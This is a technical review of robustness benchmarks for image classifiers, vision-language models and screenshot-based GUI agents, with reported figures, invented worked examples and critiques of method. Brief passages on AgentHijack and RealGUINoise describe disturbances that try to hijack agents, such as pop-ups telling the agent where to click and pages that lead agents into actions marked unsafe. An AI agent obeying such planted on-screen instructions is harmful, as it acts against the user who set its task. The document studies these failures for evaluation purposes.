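A low score can simply mean that the model was more accurate to begin with. A second measure, the relative corruption error, therefore subtracts each model's error rate on undamaged images before dividing. AlexNet misclassifies 43.5% of undamaged images and ResNet-50 misclassifies 23.9%. Suppose that for some corruption AlexNet's five error rates add up to 350 points and ResNet-50's to 260:

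corruption error = 260 / 350 ≈ 74%

relative corruption error = (260 − 5 × 23.9) / (350 − 5 × 43.5) ≈ 106%

In this invented case, ResNet-50 makes fewer errors than AlexNet on damaged images, but the damage adds slightly more errors for ResNet-50. The measured averages follow the same pattern, with a relative score of 105.0% for ResNet-50. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that robustness hardly changed between the two networks. Some later and larger designs improved it, and the best, ResNeXt-101, reached 80.1%.

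The same paper measured instability with ImageNet-P, a set of short sequences in which a photograph shifts, tilts or changes size slightly from frame to frame. When the size changed, the answer from the network ResNet-18 changed between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time. This measure resembles the flip rate in GUI studies, but it checks only whether neighbouring answers match, not whether they are correct.

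Which network did better depended on the test. Adding batch normalisation, a common training technique, to the network VGG-19 made it more robust to corruptions but less robust to the small shifts. Hendrycks and Dietterich also cite other researchers who found that training a network on one kind of blur did not protect it against other kinds. Robustness to one kind of image damage therefore does not reliably predict robustness even to another kind.

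### From damaged photographs to new ones

Real photographs usually differ because they were taken in different places or show different examples of an object, and seldom because of artificial noise. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested whether robustness to artificial corruption carries over to these natural differences. They evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions, including 38 corruptions and several sets of unaltered photographs. One of these sets, ImageNetV2, contains new photographs collected to replicate the original test set.

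Models that are more accurate on the old photographs usually score higher on the new ones too, so Taori and colleagues first fitted a curve that predicts a standard model's new score from its old one. A model's effective robustness is its actual score on the new photographs minus the predicted score. If standard models that score 80% on the old photographs usually score 70% on the new ones, a model that scores 80% and then 73% has an effective robustness of three percentage points.

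A comparison of each model's effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs, with its robustness to image corruptions found a correlation of 0.24, where 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none. Robustness to corruptions therefore accounts for roughly 6% of the variation in effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (0.24 squared). Several models handled corruptions well but showed little or no gain on ImageNetV2.

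Because averaging many corruptions could hide a useful one, Taori and colleagues also examined them individually. Robustness to brightness changes and Gaussian blur tracked robustness to the new photographs better than most, but training models with either corruption did not make them substantially more robust to those photographs. Only training on larger and more varied data helped with several kinds of natural change, and the gains were small. The best model reduced the accuracy lost on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

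This is only a precedent for GUI agents, because the models had to name an object, while a screenshot agent has to find a small target and return its position. A restyled web page also belongs partly to each of the two categories. Researchers alter it on purpose, as they do when they blur a photograph, but the browser then draws a sharp, complete page that a user could encounter.

### Vision-language models

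Screenshot agents are built on vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 of these models on 49 kinds of image alteration, most at three severities, for a total of 133 settings. The main results cover nine models and two multiple-choice tests. MMBench mostly requires looking at the picture, while MMMU-Pro has professional-level problems that also require reasoning.

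How bad an image looked to a person was a poor predictor of how much it lowered the models' scores. On MMBench, strong darkening lowered scores by 1.6 points on average, while a mild frosted-glass blur, which a viewer may barely notice, lowered them by 8.1. Most mild alterations lowered a model's score by one point or less. The largest drops, up to 34 points, came from resampling the image and from elastic distortion, which stretches small regions. Saxena and colleagues describe the models as strong on meaning but fragile in spatial matters.

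Turning an image upside down and inverting its colours are two of the simplest alterations, and both keep all the detail. Turning images upside down lowered MMBench scores more than 39 of the 42 corruptions did at their highest severity, and inverting the colours lowered them by 10.1 points. Inversion is the closest alteration in this test to a dark theme, since it turns black text on white into white text on black. But unlike a dark theme, it also turns photographs into negatives, which changes the answer to a question about the colour of a car.

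On MMMU-Pro, inversion lowered scores by only 1.4 points. Saxena and colleagues take this as a sign that perception depends on colour and reasoning does not. The models also had fewer points to lose on this benchmark. Qwen3-VL-4B scored 31.5% on MMMU-Pro with the pictures and about 24% without them, a drop of only about seven points. On MMBench, removing the pictures lowered the same model's score by 48 points.

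Studies disagree about the effect of compression. Saxena and colleagues found that models often coped well with severe noise and compression. *Evaluating Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Noisy Conditions* (Velayuthan and Tavakkoli, 2025) found that JPEG compression and motion blur sharply reduced performance across models. The results also depended on how descriptive the reference captions were. Part of the difference may come from scoring, because a caption worded differently from the reference can lose marks while a multiple-choice answer stays right. Like Saxena and colleagues, *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) found that such models are fairly robust to many common corruptions, presumably because their training data contain plenty of damaged images.

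*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) suggests that models which process an image at several scales may partly make up for blur, while those that shrink every image to one fixed size may lose fine detail more easily. It also cites MMRobustBench, a benchmark of 14 corruptions in which accuracy and robustness were only weakly correlated, so the most accurate model is not reliably the most robust.

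MMBench and MMMU-Pro are general tests that do not isolate images consisting mostly of text. Blur should affect text more than large objects, because letters consist of thin strokes. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of two pixels leaves the centre of a two-pixel stroke with 38% of its original contrast with the background, and the centre of a one-pixel stroke with 20%. The middle of a button 40 pixels wide and 20 high keeps nearly all of its contrast. After this blur, a model may still detect three buttons in a row but be unable to tell which one is "Save".

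### Blur and low resolution in click-locating models

Corruption tests on screenshots are rarer. *On the Robustness of GUI Grounding Models Against Image Attacks* (Zhao, Chen and Wang, 2025), which predates WinDeskGround, tested SeeClick, OS-Atlas and UGround on ScreenSpot-v2. It used Gaussian noise, Gaussian blur, random colour changes and contrast changes, but left out rotation, perspective and lighting changes because a screenshot involves no camera. The corruptions had little effect on accuracy, and the largest drop was about 5%, for OS-Atlas with blur. In the same study, images deliberately altered by an attacker reduced accuracy far more than ordinary noise did.

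Reducing the resolution was much more harmful than any of the four. Zhao and colleagues give the smallest limit as "256x784 pixels", which probably means 256 patches of 28 by 28 pixels, or about 200,000 pixels. A 1920×1080 screenshot would have to shrink by a factor of 3.2 in each direction to fit, which would leave 14-pixel-high letters between four and five pixels high. SeeClick already works at this size. The table gives hit rates without any attack.

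| Targets | OS-Atlas, high resolution | OS-Atlas, low | UGround, high resolution | UGround, low | SeeClick, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile, text | 94.1% | 72.4% | 96.2% | 94.5% | 78.6% |
| Mobile, icons and widgets | 73.0% | 41.2% | 83.9% | 70.1% | 48.8% |
| Desktop, text | 92.8% | 48.5% | 94.9% | 85.1% | 73.2% |
| Desktop, icons and widgets | 66.4% | 26.4% | 75.7% | 55.0% | 29.3% |
| Web, text | 89.3% | 43.2% | 91.9% | 65.8% | 59.8% |
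| Web, icons and widgets | 78.3% | 37.4% | 78.3% | 50.7% | 22.7% |
| Average of the six | 82.3% | 44.9% | 86.8% | 70.2% | 52.1% |

OS-Atlas lost 37 points on average and UGround 17, although they started within five points of each other. At high resolution, UGround found text on web pages almost as reliably as on phones, but at low resolution it was 29 points worse on web pages. Phones have larger elements relative to the screen, so their text stays legible at lower resolutions. Zhao and colleagues also credit the simpler design of phone interfaces.

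SeeClick outscored OS-Atlas at the low resolution, although it ranks well below OS-Atlas on other tests. A model that always receives small images may have learned to use them better than one that usually receives larger images.

The comparison between blur and shrinking depends on the strengths that Zhao and colleagues chose, and a heavier blur would have reduced performance more. Shrinking also reduces the number of patches in a screenshot, which blur does not, so several buttons may fall within a single patch.

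Zhao and colleagues justify their noise tests by pointing to different operating systems, themes, resolutions and rendering software, which blur edges and vary colours. In effect, they treat random colour changes as a substitute for a new theme. This substitute is doubtful because a random change shifts the whole picture in the same way and usually leaves dark text dark, whereas a theme recolours the background, text and buttons separately. In OpenApps, UI-TARS lost 63 points under a dark theme at one resolution and almost none at two others. The models and tasks differ between the two studies, but a small loss from random colour changes is weak evidence that an agent will cope with a dark theme.

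### Nine disturbances in AgentHijack

In AgentHijack, Sun and colleagues define robustness as an agent's average success at whole tasks under a set of common corruptions, much as Hendrycks and Dietterich do for image classifiers in ImageNet-C. However, none of the nine corruptions is blur or noise. Four alter only the screenshot, and the other five alter the actual computer.

| Corruption | What the program does | Acts on | Net drop, UI-TARS-1.5-7B (points) | Net drop, average of nine agents (points) |
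|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-up | Draws a window telling the agent where to click | Screenshot | 13.9 | 5.5 |
| Resolution change | Shrinks the image to half its width and height | Screenshot | 12.5 | 4.2 |
| Marks | Draws 50 red stars | Screenshot | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Subtitle | Writes a line of large text near the bottom | Screenshot | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Extra application | Opens an unrelated program at the start | Computer | 5.0 | 3.1 |
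| Accidental touch | Clicks a random button at the third step | Computer | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| Minimised applications | Hides all windows at the third step | Computer | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Network error | Blocks the internet connection | Computer | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Lock screen | Locks the computer before the task starts | Computer | 13.7 | 5.2 |

UI-TARS-1.5 solved 24.2% of the tasks on a clean desktop. Sun and colleagues give its average under corruption as 18.7%, but that figure includes the clean score. The nine corrupted conditions alone average 18.1%, a net drop of about six points. The nine agents together average only 11.1% on a clean desktop, so a drop of 5.5 points is half of their successes. Newer models solve far more of the same tasks than these older agents.

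Three of the largest drops for UI-TARS-1.5 need qualifying. The pop-up exists only in the screenshot, so an agent that clicks its "OK" button clicks whatever is underneath. If the program redraws the pop-up on every screenshot, the agent can never close it, whereas a person could close a real one in one click.

The lock screen is also unfair because the prompt for the general-purpose models includes the computer's password, while the prompt for the UI-TARS agents does not. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the password, lost 0.3 points, while the three UI-TARS agents lost between 8 and 14.

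The resolution change in AgentHijack is an image corruption, because the agent receives a shrunken copy of the full screen. On a real monitor with fewer pixels, applications would rearrange themselves to fit. Sun and colleagues report that clicks missed their targets after the change, which could be due to lost detail or to faulty conversion of the coordinates back to the full-size screen. Their published algorithm includes no step for this conversion, although another part of the program may do it. Some conversion probably took place, because without it nearly every click would have landed in the wrong place, yet UI-TARS-1.5 kept almost half of its successes.

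Fifty red stars, which may cover buttons, lowered UI-TARS-1.5's score by less than one point. The strong darkening in Saxena and colleagues' tests also looked disruptive but did little damage.

### Why blur and a redesign may expose different weaknesses

Each kind of change affects some of the cues that a model can use to find a target and leaves others alone.

| Change | Fine detail | Colours | Positions |
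|---|---|---|---|
| Blur or noise | Lost | Roughly the same | The same |
| New theme | Kept | Different | Mostly the same |
| New layout | Kept | The same | Different |
| Shrinking the finished screenshot | Lost | The same | New pixel coordinates, same relative places |
| Zooming out the page | Partly lost | The same | Different |

A model that can read every label but was trained on few dark pages might handle a new layout and fail on a new theme. One that relies on remembered positions could do well on blurred screenshots, where the Save button is in its usual place, and fail when the button moves. Websites often change their designs, test alternative layouts on some visitors and use seasonal themes, so Wang and colleagues warn that an agent that relies on fixed visual patterns could fail after a single redesign. However, their own restyled pages lowered the average hit rate by only about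 one point.

Shrinking a screenshot removes detail, as blur does, and changes the pixel coordinates of every element. Models that give positions as fractions of the screen avoid the coordinate problem when the program shrinks a finished screenshot, but not when a page is zoomed out, because zooming also moves elements relative to the window. A corruption test that shrinks the image should therefore predict failures on high-resolution monitors and zoomed-out pages better than failures on dark themes.

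There are also reasons to expect some link between the accuracy a model loses on corrupted screenshots and the accuracy it loses on redesigned interfaces. A 28-pixel border moved GTA1's clicks, and a model that unstable may miss more targets after any alteration. A model trained on more varied screens may have learned several ways to recognise a button, and may be able to use one when another fails. Finding out how strong the link is requires measuring both drops on the same models.

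### What a test of prediction would measure

Suppose researchers run several models on the same tasks under three conditions: the original interface, a corrupted screenshot of it and a changed interface. Each model then has two net drops. Corruption tests predict interface failures if the models with the smallest drop from corruption also have the smallest drop from the interface change. The rank correlation measures this. Researchers number the models from smallest to largest drop, once for each kind, and take *d* as the difference between a model's two ranks. For *n* models without ties,

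rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

A rank correlation is 1 if two lists have the same order, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. The following figures are invented.

| Model | Original | Blurred | Dark theme | Drop from blur | Drop from theme | Rank for blur | Rank for theme | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 86% | 77% | 4 | 13 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
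| B | 86% | 78% | 83% | 8 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 84% | 72% | 75% | 12 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 88% | 72% | 70% | 16 | 18 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 82% | 62% | 75% | 20 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| Average | 86% | 74% | 76% | 12 | 10 | | | |

The squared differences add up to 20, so the rank correlation is 1 − 6 × 20 / 120 = 0. Blur and the dark theme hurt the models by similar amounts on average, but a model's loss from one doesn't help predict its loss from the other. A developer who picked model A because it withstood blur best would get the second-largest drop when users switched to the dark theme. So if one study reports a drop of about ten points from corruption and another reports a similar drop from themes, that isn't evidence that one test can replace the other.

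Raw scores can also mislead. If the researchers ranked the five models by their hit rates on blurred and dark screens, instead of by how far those rates fell from the original score, the correlation would be about 0.66. Much of that correlation comes from some models being better at everything, an effect that Taori and colleagues removed before comparing photographs.

### A rough estimate from AgentHijack

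Nobody appears to have published a correlation between screenshot agents' losses from image corruption and their losses from interface changes. A rough version can be calculated from AgentHijack, in which Sun and colleagues ran the same nine agents on the same tasks with a shrunken screenshot, which damages the image, and with an extra application open, which changes the real screen. The agents' clean success rates differ greatly, and an agent that solves 4% of tasks can lose at most four percentage points, so the table gives the share of its clean successes that each agent lost.

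| Agent | Clean success rate | Lost with a half-size screenshot | Lost with an extra application |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5V | 4.2% | 13% | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 4.0% | 59% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 11.0% | 42% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 10% | 32% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.2% | 40% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.1% | 14% | 66% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 16.2% | 38% | 15% |
| UI-TARS-72B | 22.4% | 36% | 15% |
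| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 24.2% | 52% | 20% |

The rank correlation between the last two columns is about 0.32. It rises to 0.51 if drops are measured in percentage points, partly because agents with more successes can lose more of them in both conditions. With nine agents, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.70 to be statistically significant, so the result is compatible with either no link or a fairly strong one.

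Gemini and UI-TARS-1.5 are the clearest cases of disagreement between the two tests. Gemini's success rate fell little when the screenshot was shrunk, but it lost two thirds of its successes when another program was open. UI-TARS-1.5 lost half of its successes with the smaller screenshot and a fifth with the extra program open.

The estimate has serious weaknesses. The smallest loss in the resolution results, 0.56 points, is about two of the 369 tasks and could be due to chance in a single run. Three of the nine agents belong to one family and behaved alike. An extra application is also a poor substitute for a redesign, since it may cover the task's window, which a new theme would not.

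A proper test would take few resources because GUI-Perturbed already has matched versions of its 390 items. Researchers could blur, compress and shrink the original screenshots, run many models on all the versions, and correlate the drops from corruption with those from interface changes. The main difficulty is that the drops are small relative to their error. To estimate the standard error of a net drop, divide the flip rate by the number of items and take the square root. With 390 items and a flip rate of 15.5%, as after the zoom, it is about two points. UI-TARS-1.5 lost 6.2 points on direct instructions and GTA1 lost 3.6, so even their order is uncertain. Such errors push the correlation towards zero and could hide a real link. Four times as many items would halve the error.

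The test would also need many models. With 20, only a rank correlation above about 0.45 would be statistically significant. If the true correlation is as weak as the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found for photographs, researchers would need about 130 models for an 80% chance of detecting it. Models that share a parent would provide less evidence than independent ones.

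## Interface noise in whole tasks and the stage that fails

Blur, themes and zoom change only how an interface looks. In real use, agents also face slow-loading pages, pop-ups and misleading content. Two 2026 benchmarks test agents on whole tasks with both appearance changes and these other disturbances. *RealGUINoise*, from September, measures how much each kind of disturbance lowers the performance of seven agents. AndroidReality, which Liu and colleagues released in August, also tries to identify the stage of the agent's loop where a failure begins.

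### How RealGUINoise disturbs a task

The benchmark has 172 web tasks and 35 phone tasks. For the web tasks, the researchers saved copies of sites such as Amazon, the BBC and Wikipedia and used a program to add the disturbances. For the phone tasks, they edited the source code of five open Android apps. Every task has a clean and a noisy version, and each agent attempts each version three times with at most ten steps. GPT-5.5 judges the recordings against written criteria. Its judgments of success matched those of human annotators in 94% of a sample of runs.

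The seven agents are frameworks, meaning programs that wrap a language model in a control loop. Six of them run on GPT-5.5, and the seventh, Claude Computer Use, runs on Claude Opus 4.8. The score is the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in three tries. The researchers report the relative loss:

relative loss = (clean score − noisy score) / clean score

Every agent's success rate fell, with losses relative to its starting rate ranging from 13.8% for OpenManus to 78.6% for AppAgent. These percentages exaggerate some differences between agents. Self-Operating Computer fell from 85.6% to 71.4% and WebVoyager from 31.3% to 17.9%, which are almost the same net drops, at 14.2 and 13.4 points. Their relative losses are 16.6% and 42.9% because WebVoyager had far fewer successes to begin with.

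The largest loss, AppAgent's, also comes from a small sample. AppAgent and Mobile-Agent-E, the two phone agents, each solved 14 of the 35 clean tasks. With noise, AppAgent solved three and Mobile-Agent-E nine.

Counting a task as solved if any of three tries succeeds also makes agents look steadier than they would to a user. Suppose noise lowers an agent's chance of solving a task from 90% to 60% per try. Its chance of succeeding at least once in three tries falls only from 99.9% to 93.6%, because 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936. The success rate therefore drops by a third for a user who asks once, but by only about 6% on the benchmark.

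The 42 kinds of noise fall into four groups.

| Group | Examples | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | Small or low-contrast text, inverted colours, cookie banners | 16.0% |
| Behavioural | CAPTCHAs, menus that open only on hovering, sideways scrolling | 23.1% |
| Logical | Dialect, misleading or contradictory content | 26.7% |
| Temporal | Slow loading, sudden redirects, incoming calls | 35.3% |

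Visual noise did the least damage and temporal noise the most. Some temporal noise changes more than the interface's appearance. One kind shows an error page instead of the requested page, and another offers a "retry" button that always leads back to the same error. People who attempted a sample of the noisy tasks finished all of them within ten steps.

Noise also led agents to take actions that the researchers had marked as unsafe. Some disturbances send the agent to a page that reads "You are hijacked!". The share of Claude Computer Use's runs with no unsafe action or consequence fell from 98.6% to 78.6%, the largest drop among the web agents.

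### Visual noise on its own

The visual group most closely matches the appearance changes in earlier experiments. It changes the typeface, text size, text colour, line spacing and brightness, but it also includes cookie banners, autoplaying videos, pop-ups with a tiny close button, and a switch of language. The phone version adds a dark layer over the app, smaller text and controls, a rotation to landscape, and a full-screen advertisement.

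The average therefore combines very different effects. Blurring a page and removing its colours had almost no effect on the agents' success, just as blur only mildly affects models that locate elements. Embedding another web page in the middle of the first, which the researchers also count as visual noise, left the agents with no successes.

| Agent | What the model receives | How it chooses where to click | Relative loss under visual noise |
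|---|---|---|---|
| OpenManus | Text output from its tools | Tool commands | 6.2% |
| Claude Computer Use | Screenshot | Coordinates | 6.6% |
| Self-Operating Computer | Screenshot | Coordinates | 10.1% |
| Mobile-Agent-E | Screenshot, recognised text and icons | Coordinates | 12.5% |
| WebVoyager | Screenshot with marked elements, their text | Element | 20.0% |
| Browser-Use | Screenshot and page structure | Element | 41.4% |
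| AppAgent | Screenshot with labels, list of elements | Element | 62.5% |

The three agents that give coordinates lost less performance than the three that pick an element from a list. In OpenApps, by contrast, the agents that read the accessibility tree were mostly steady in the dark theme, while the performance of UI-TARS, which gave coordinates, collapsed. The kind of noise may explain the difference. A theme doesn't alter the text in the tree, but a banner or an embedded page adds elements to the page's structure, and a transparent frame can intercept a click meant for the button beneath it. The researchers suggest that such a mismatch between the page's structure, the picture and the click explains the pattern, which they call exploratory because the agents also differ in many other ways.

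OpenManus received no screenshots, so changes to the pixels alone could not affect it. It still lost 6.2%, almost as much as Claude Computer Use, which received only screenshots and lost 6.6%. Part of OpenManus's loss may come from noise that alters the page's text, and part from variation between runs. Claude's loss is therefore weak evidence that visual noise harmed it.

The researchers publish no separate scores for smaller phone text or for rotation, and the sample would be too small to support them. The 35 phone tasks are spread evenly over five apps, and there are seven kinds of phone noise. If each kind has five tasks, the four visual kinds cover 20 tasks. The losses of 12.5% and 62.5% would then match losing one and five of eight successful tasks.

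### The action difference rate

An agent can finish a task despite the noise but take a very different route. The action difference rate measures the gap between the two routes. Each step counts as a unit made up of the screen before the action, the action itself, and the screen after it. GPT-5.5 lines up the steps of the noisy run with those of a clean run, ignoring differences that don't matter for the task, and counts the edits that would turn one into the other:

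action difference rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / number of steps in the clean run

Suppose a clean run on a shopping site has four steps: click the search box, type "white dress", press the search button, and report the first result. If a cookie banner appears and the agent closes it and continues as before, the noisy run has one extra step, and the rate is 1/4 = 0.25. The rate exceeds 1 when the noisy run has more extra steps than the clean run has steps. Each extra step raises the rate more when the clean run is short, because it is divided by a smaller number.

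Visual noise produced the highest average rate of the four groups, 1.15, although it caused the fewest task failures. Among pairs where the clean and noisy runs both succeeded, the rate averaged 0.81. The researchers take this as a sign that noise substantially changes an agent's behaviour even when the outcome is the same.

That conclusion needs a comparison between two clean runs. Suppose the agent repeats the shopping task on the clean page and, after clicking the search box, types the words and presses Enter in one step before reporting the result. One step differs and one is missing, so the rate is 2/4 = 0.5 without any noise. Repeated runs on OSWorld showed that agents often take different routes on identical screens. The researchers ran every clean task three times but did not report the rate between those runs. They stored the recordings, so they could calculate it without running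 the agents again.

To check the measure, they altered recorded runs by hand, adding, removing and replacing a known number of steps, and confirmed that the judge counted the right number. This tests the counting but doesn't measure how much two ordinary runs differ.

With the mildest noise, a heavy shadow on the text, successful runs differed from the clean ones by only 0.24. A shadow is unlikely to make two runs more alike, so the clean baseline for those tasks is probably no higher. The pop-up with the tiny close button gave the largest difference, 1.60. If a baseline near 0.24 held for all tasks, noise would account for most of the 0.81. This is only a rough indication, because each kind of web noise probably has only four or five tasks, and tasks with several equally good routes would have a higher baseline.

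A high rate also doesn't indicate failure. Self-Operating Computer had the highest average rate, 1.34, and the best success under noise, perhaps because it kept trying alternatives. A rate can be low because the agent stops early and has little time to diverge. AppAgent had the lowest rate, 0.79, and the worst success.

### Benchmarks that study interruptions

Temporal noise was the most harmful group in RealGUINoise, and three other benchmarks focus on interruptions. Yang, Song and colleagues (2025) recorded people using websites and Windows programs to build *GUI-Robust*, a dataset of 5,318 tasks. Of these, 200 contain an anomaly such as a login page, a CAPTCHA, an advertisement or a lost connection. Liu and colleagues compare AndroidReality with D-GARA, an earlier phone benchmark. *ENVS* (Zhou, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) introduces OSWorld-Noisy, which interrupts an agent during OSWorld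 tasks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Setting | Interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Robust | 200 with an anomaly | Recorded screenshots | Seven types |
| D-GARA | 152 | Live Android emulator | About five types, including pop-ups and network failures |
| OSWorld-Noisy | 300 | Live Linux desktop | One per task, such as a notification, a dialog or another program taking the focus |

GUI-Robust uses recorded screenshots, so a wrong click doesn't change what the agent sees next. It therefore tests whether an agent responds correctly to an anomaly, but not whether it can recover from a mistake. Unlike many benchmarks, it lets the agent choose to wait or ask a person for help. Asking for help can be the correct answer to a CAPTCHA or an unexpected login page.

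In the two live benchmarks, the agent has to deal with the consequences of its mistakes. OSWorld-Noisy is the gentler of the two. Its interruptions never type into the task's window or touch its files, and the agent can always recover in a few actions. UI-TARS-1.5-7B solved 22.7% of the tasks at least once in eight tries on the quiet desktop and 20.3% with an interruption, a difference of about seven tasks out of 300. Counting one success in eight tries as a solved task hides even more unreliability than counting one in three. Only nine of the 153 programs that generate the interruptions disturb the target window itself, for example by moving, shrinking or covering it, so the small drop is weak evidence about the effect of such changes.

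Zhou and colleagues also trained one version of the model on successful runs collected on quiet desktops and another on successful runs collected partly under interruptions. When tested with an interruption, the first solved 28.3% of the tasks and the second 29.0%. The extra training helped a good deal, but including interruptions in it barely changed the number of tasks solved.

### The three stages in AndroidReality

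AndroidReality assigns each disturbance to one part of the agent's loop. Liu and colleagues take these parts from the Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model in which, at each step, an agent observes a state and takes an action, and the world moves to a new state.

| Stage | What Liu and colleagues change | Disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| State | What the agent sees | Text size (two), display size and density (two), dark theme, landscape, date format, partly loaded page |
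| Action | Whether and when its action takes effect | Delayed or dropped taps, loading or frozen screens, an app that hangs, a jump to the home screen |
| Transition | Which screen comes next | Ten kinds of pop-up, advertisement, notification and update prompt |

There are 24 disturbances, and the first six of the eight in the state group are appearance changes in the strict sense.

Each of the 116 tasks received one disturbance, chosen in advance and the same for every model. To find the drop at a stage, Liu and colleagues compare success on that stage's tasks with and without the disturbance. The net drops of four models, in percentage points, were:

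| Model | State | Action | Transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-1.5-4B | 25.0 | 12.5 | 2.3 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 13.6 | 19.6 | 26.1 |
| UI-TARS-7B | 3.5 | 4.4 | 12.6 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 34.7 | 39.2 | 36.9 |

Of these four models, only GUI-Owl-1.5-4B fits Liu and colleagues' conclusion that display changes do the most harm. The other three lost more to at least one other stage, and the state drops range from 3.5 to 34.7 points, so they are less uniform than Liu and colleagues describe. The UI-TARS figures are also less reliable, because Liu and colleagues took the clean scores from the models' original paper, not from their own runs.

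The stages were also tested on different tasks. The percentages are consistent with 44 tasks in the state group, 28 in the action group and 44 in the transition group. These sets were not equally hard for GUI-Owl-1.5-4B, which solved 55% of the state tasks on a clean phone but only 32% of the transition tasks. Liu and colleagues point out that a model that solves few tasks to begin with has few successes to lose. That explains only part of the difference between the stages, since the model lost 46% of its successes in the state group and 7% in the transition group. Applying every stage's disturbances to all 116 tasks would remove the differences in task difficulty.

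The results for single appearance changes are more striking but come from even fewer tasks. The "compact" display setting, which lowers the density to 85% and the screen size to 94%, cut the average success of six GUI-Owl models from 59% to 13%. The dark theme was among the most harmful changes for GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, but GUI-Owl-1.5-8B did better with it than without it. Both models struggled in landscape. The compact setting appears to have had about eight tasks, and every model attempted each disturbed task only once, so the difference between the two models' dark theme results may be due to chance.

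A drop of 47 points is surprisingly large for a 15% reduction in density. In GUI-Perturbed, zooming out to 70% lowered single-click scores by three to eight points, though small losses add up over a whole task. The compact setting hurt all six models, but the stronger "zoomed out" setting, with a density of 76%, did not hurt every model. Different tasks could explain this, as could a fault in the program. If the program still converted clicks using the original screen size after the screen had shrunk to 94%, a tap near the bottom of a screen originally 2400 pixels high would land up to 144 pixels too low. Liu and colleagues don't report checking for this.

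### How a failure gets its label

Liu and colleagues also reviewed the failed runs, including the screenshots, actions and models' written reasoning. They describe four recurring types of failure and link each to a stage.

| Type | What happens | Linked stage |
|---|---|---|
| Stale coordinates | The agent taps where the target used to be and keeps repeating the tap | State |
| Silent action failure | An action doesn't have the intended effect, and the agent carries on as if it had | Action |
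| Off-task engagement | The agent works through an interruption as if it were part of the task | Transition |
| Goal drift | The agent closes the interruption but then resumes wrongly or stops | Transition |

They say these types account for most of the failures caused by disturbances, but they give no counts and don't report whether a second reader assigned the same labels.

The first type resembles the loops of UI-TARS in the dark theme of OpenApps. It contains two errors. The first missed tap is a grounding failure, and repeating the same tap dozens of times is a failure to revise the plan.

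An agent can fail at a different stage from the one researchers disturb. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, an agent had to save a new contact's name and phone number on a phone with smaller text. It filled in the name correctly but entered the phone number in the Company field, then saved the contact. Smaller text belongs to the state group of disturbances, but Liu and colleagues list the failure under silent action failures, which they link to the action stage, although the phone executed every action faithfully. The agent made a grounding error when it hit the wrong field, then a planning error when it failed to check the result.

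A state disturbance can also cause a pure planning error if, for example, landscape mode pushes the Save button out of view and the agent concludes that the app cannot save. A notification is a transition disturbance, but if it covers the top of the screen, the agent may tap the banner instead of the button beneath it. A delayed tap can also lead the agent to hit the wrong target if a list moves before the next tap lands. If the agent reliably solves the clean task, the stage therefore shows what caused a failure, but not which ability the agent lacked.

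Liu and colleagues designed a remedy based on their types of failure. Before each action, the same model checks four things, including whether the last action worked as intended and whether something off-task is covering the screen. If it finds a problem, it takes a few corrective steps before resuming the task. With this check, GUI-Owl-7B failed 50 disturbed tasks instead of 60, and 35 clean tasks instead of 44. The gap between disturbed and clean tasks hardly changed, from 16 failures to 15, so the check made the agent better in general but no more robust. This suggests that these failures are common on ordinary screens too.

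### Supplying the correct click

A cleaner way to separate grounding from planning is to take over one of the two jobs. Researchers would run the same agent on the original and the changed interface twice, once with its own clicks and once with correct ones:

1. The agent names its next action and target in words, such as "click the Save button".
2. A program looks up that element in the accessibility tree and clicks its centre.
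3. If the element isn't visible, the program reports this, and the agent has to decide what to do.

The program must carry out the agent's choice even when it is wrong, for example when the agent chooses Cancel by mistake. The following results are invented.

| | Original interface | Changed interface | Net drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own clicks | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Correct clicks | 75% | 70% | 5 points |

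Here, the drop shrinks from 20 points to 5 when the agent no longer has to aim, so grounding explains most of the damage. If the drop were still 20 points, the change would have harmed the agent's decisions or its reading of the screen.

Reading errors can look like planning errors. An agent that misreads a faint price and chooses the wrong product would fail even if it clicked correctly. Adding a condition in which the agent also receives the screen's text in readable form would help separate the two kinds of error. Researchers would also need a rule for vague descriptions, because "the Save button" may match two elements. Single-click tests such as GUI-Perturbed already measure clicking separately from planning, because they name the target.

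Neither *RealGUINoise* nor Liu and colleagues ran this test, but some earlier experiments contain parts of it. In OSWorld's window test, the agent chose numbered boxes instead of positions and still lost most of its successes when the window shrank, which points to planning. However, the test did not include the same agent choosing its own click positions. Gurbuz and colleagues replaced only the model that locates elements, but on unchanged pages, so their gain in completed tasks measures how much poor grounding matters in general, not how much of the drop it causes when the interface changes. Repeating their experiment on altered versions of the same pages would come close to the full test.

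In RealGUINoise, Browser-Use lost 41% of its successes under visual noise, even though it picks elements from the page's structure and doesn't have to aim at pixels. Poor aim therefore cannot explain much of that loss, although a banner may still have blocked some clicks on the correct element.

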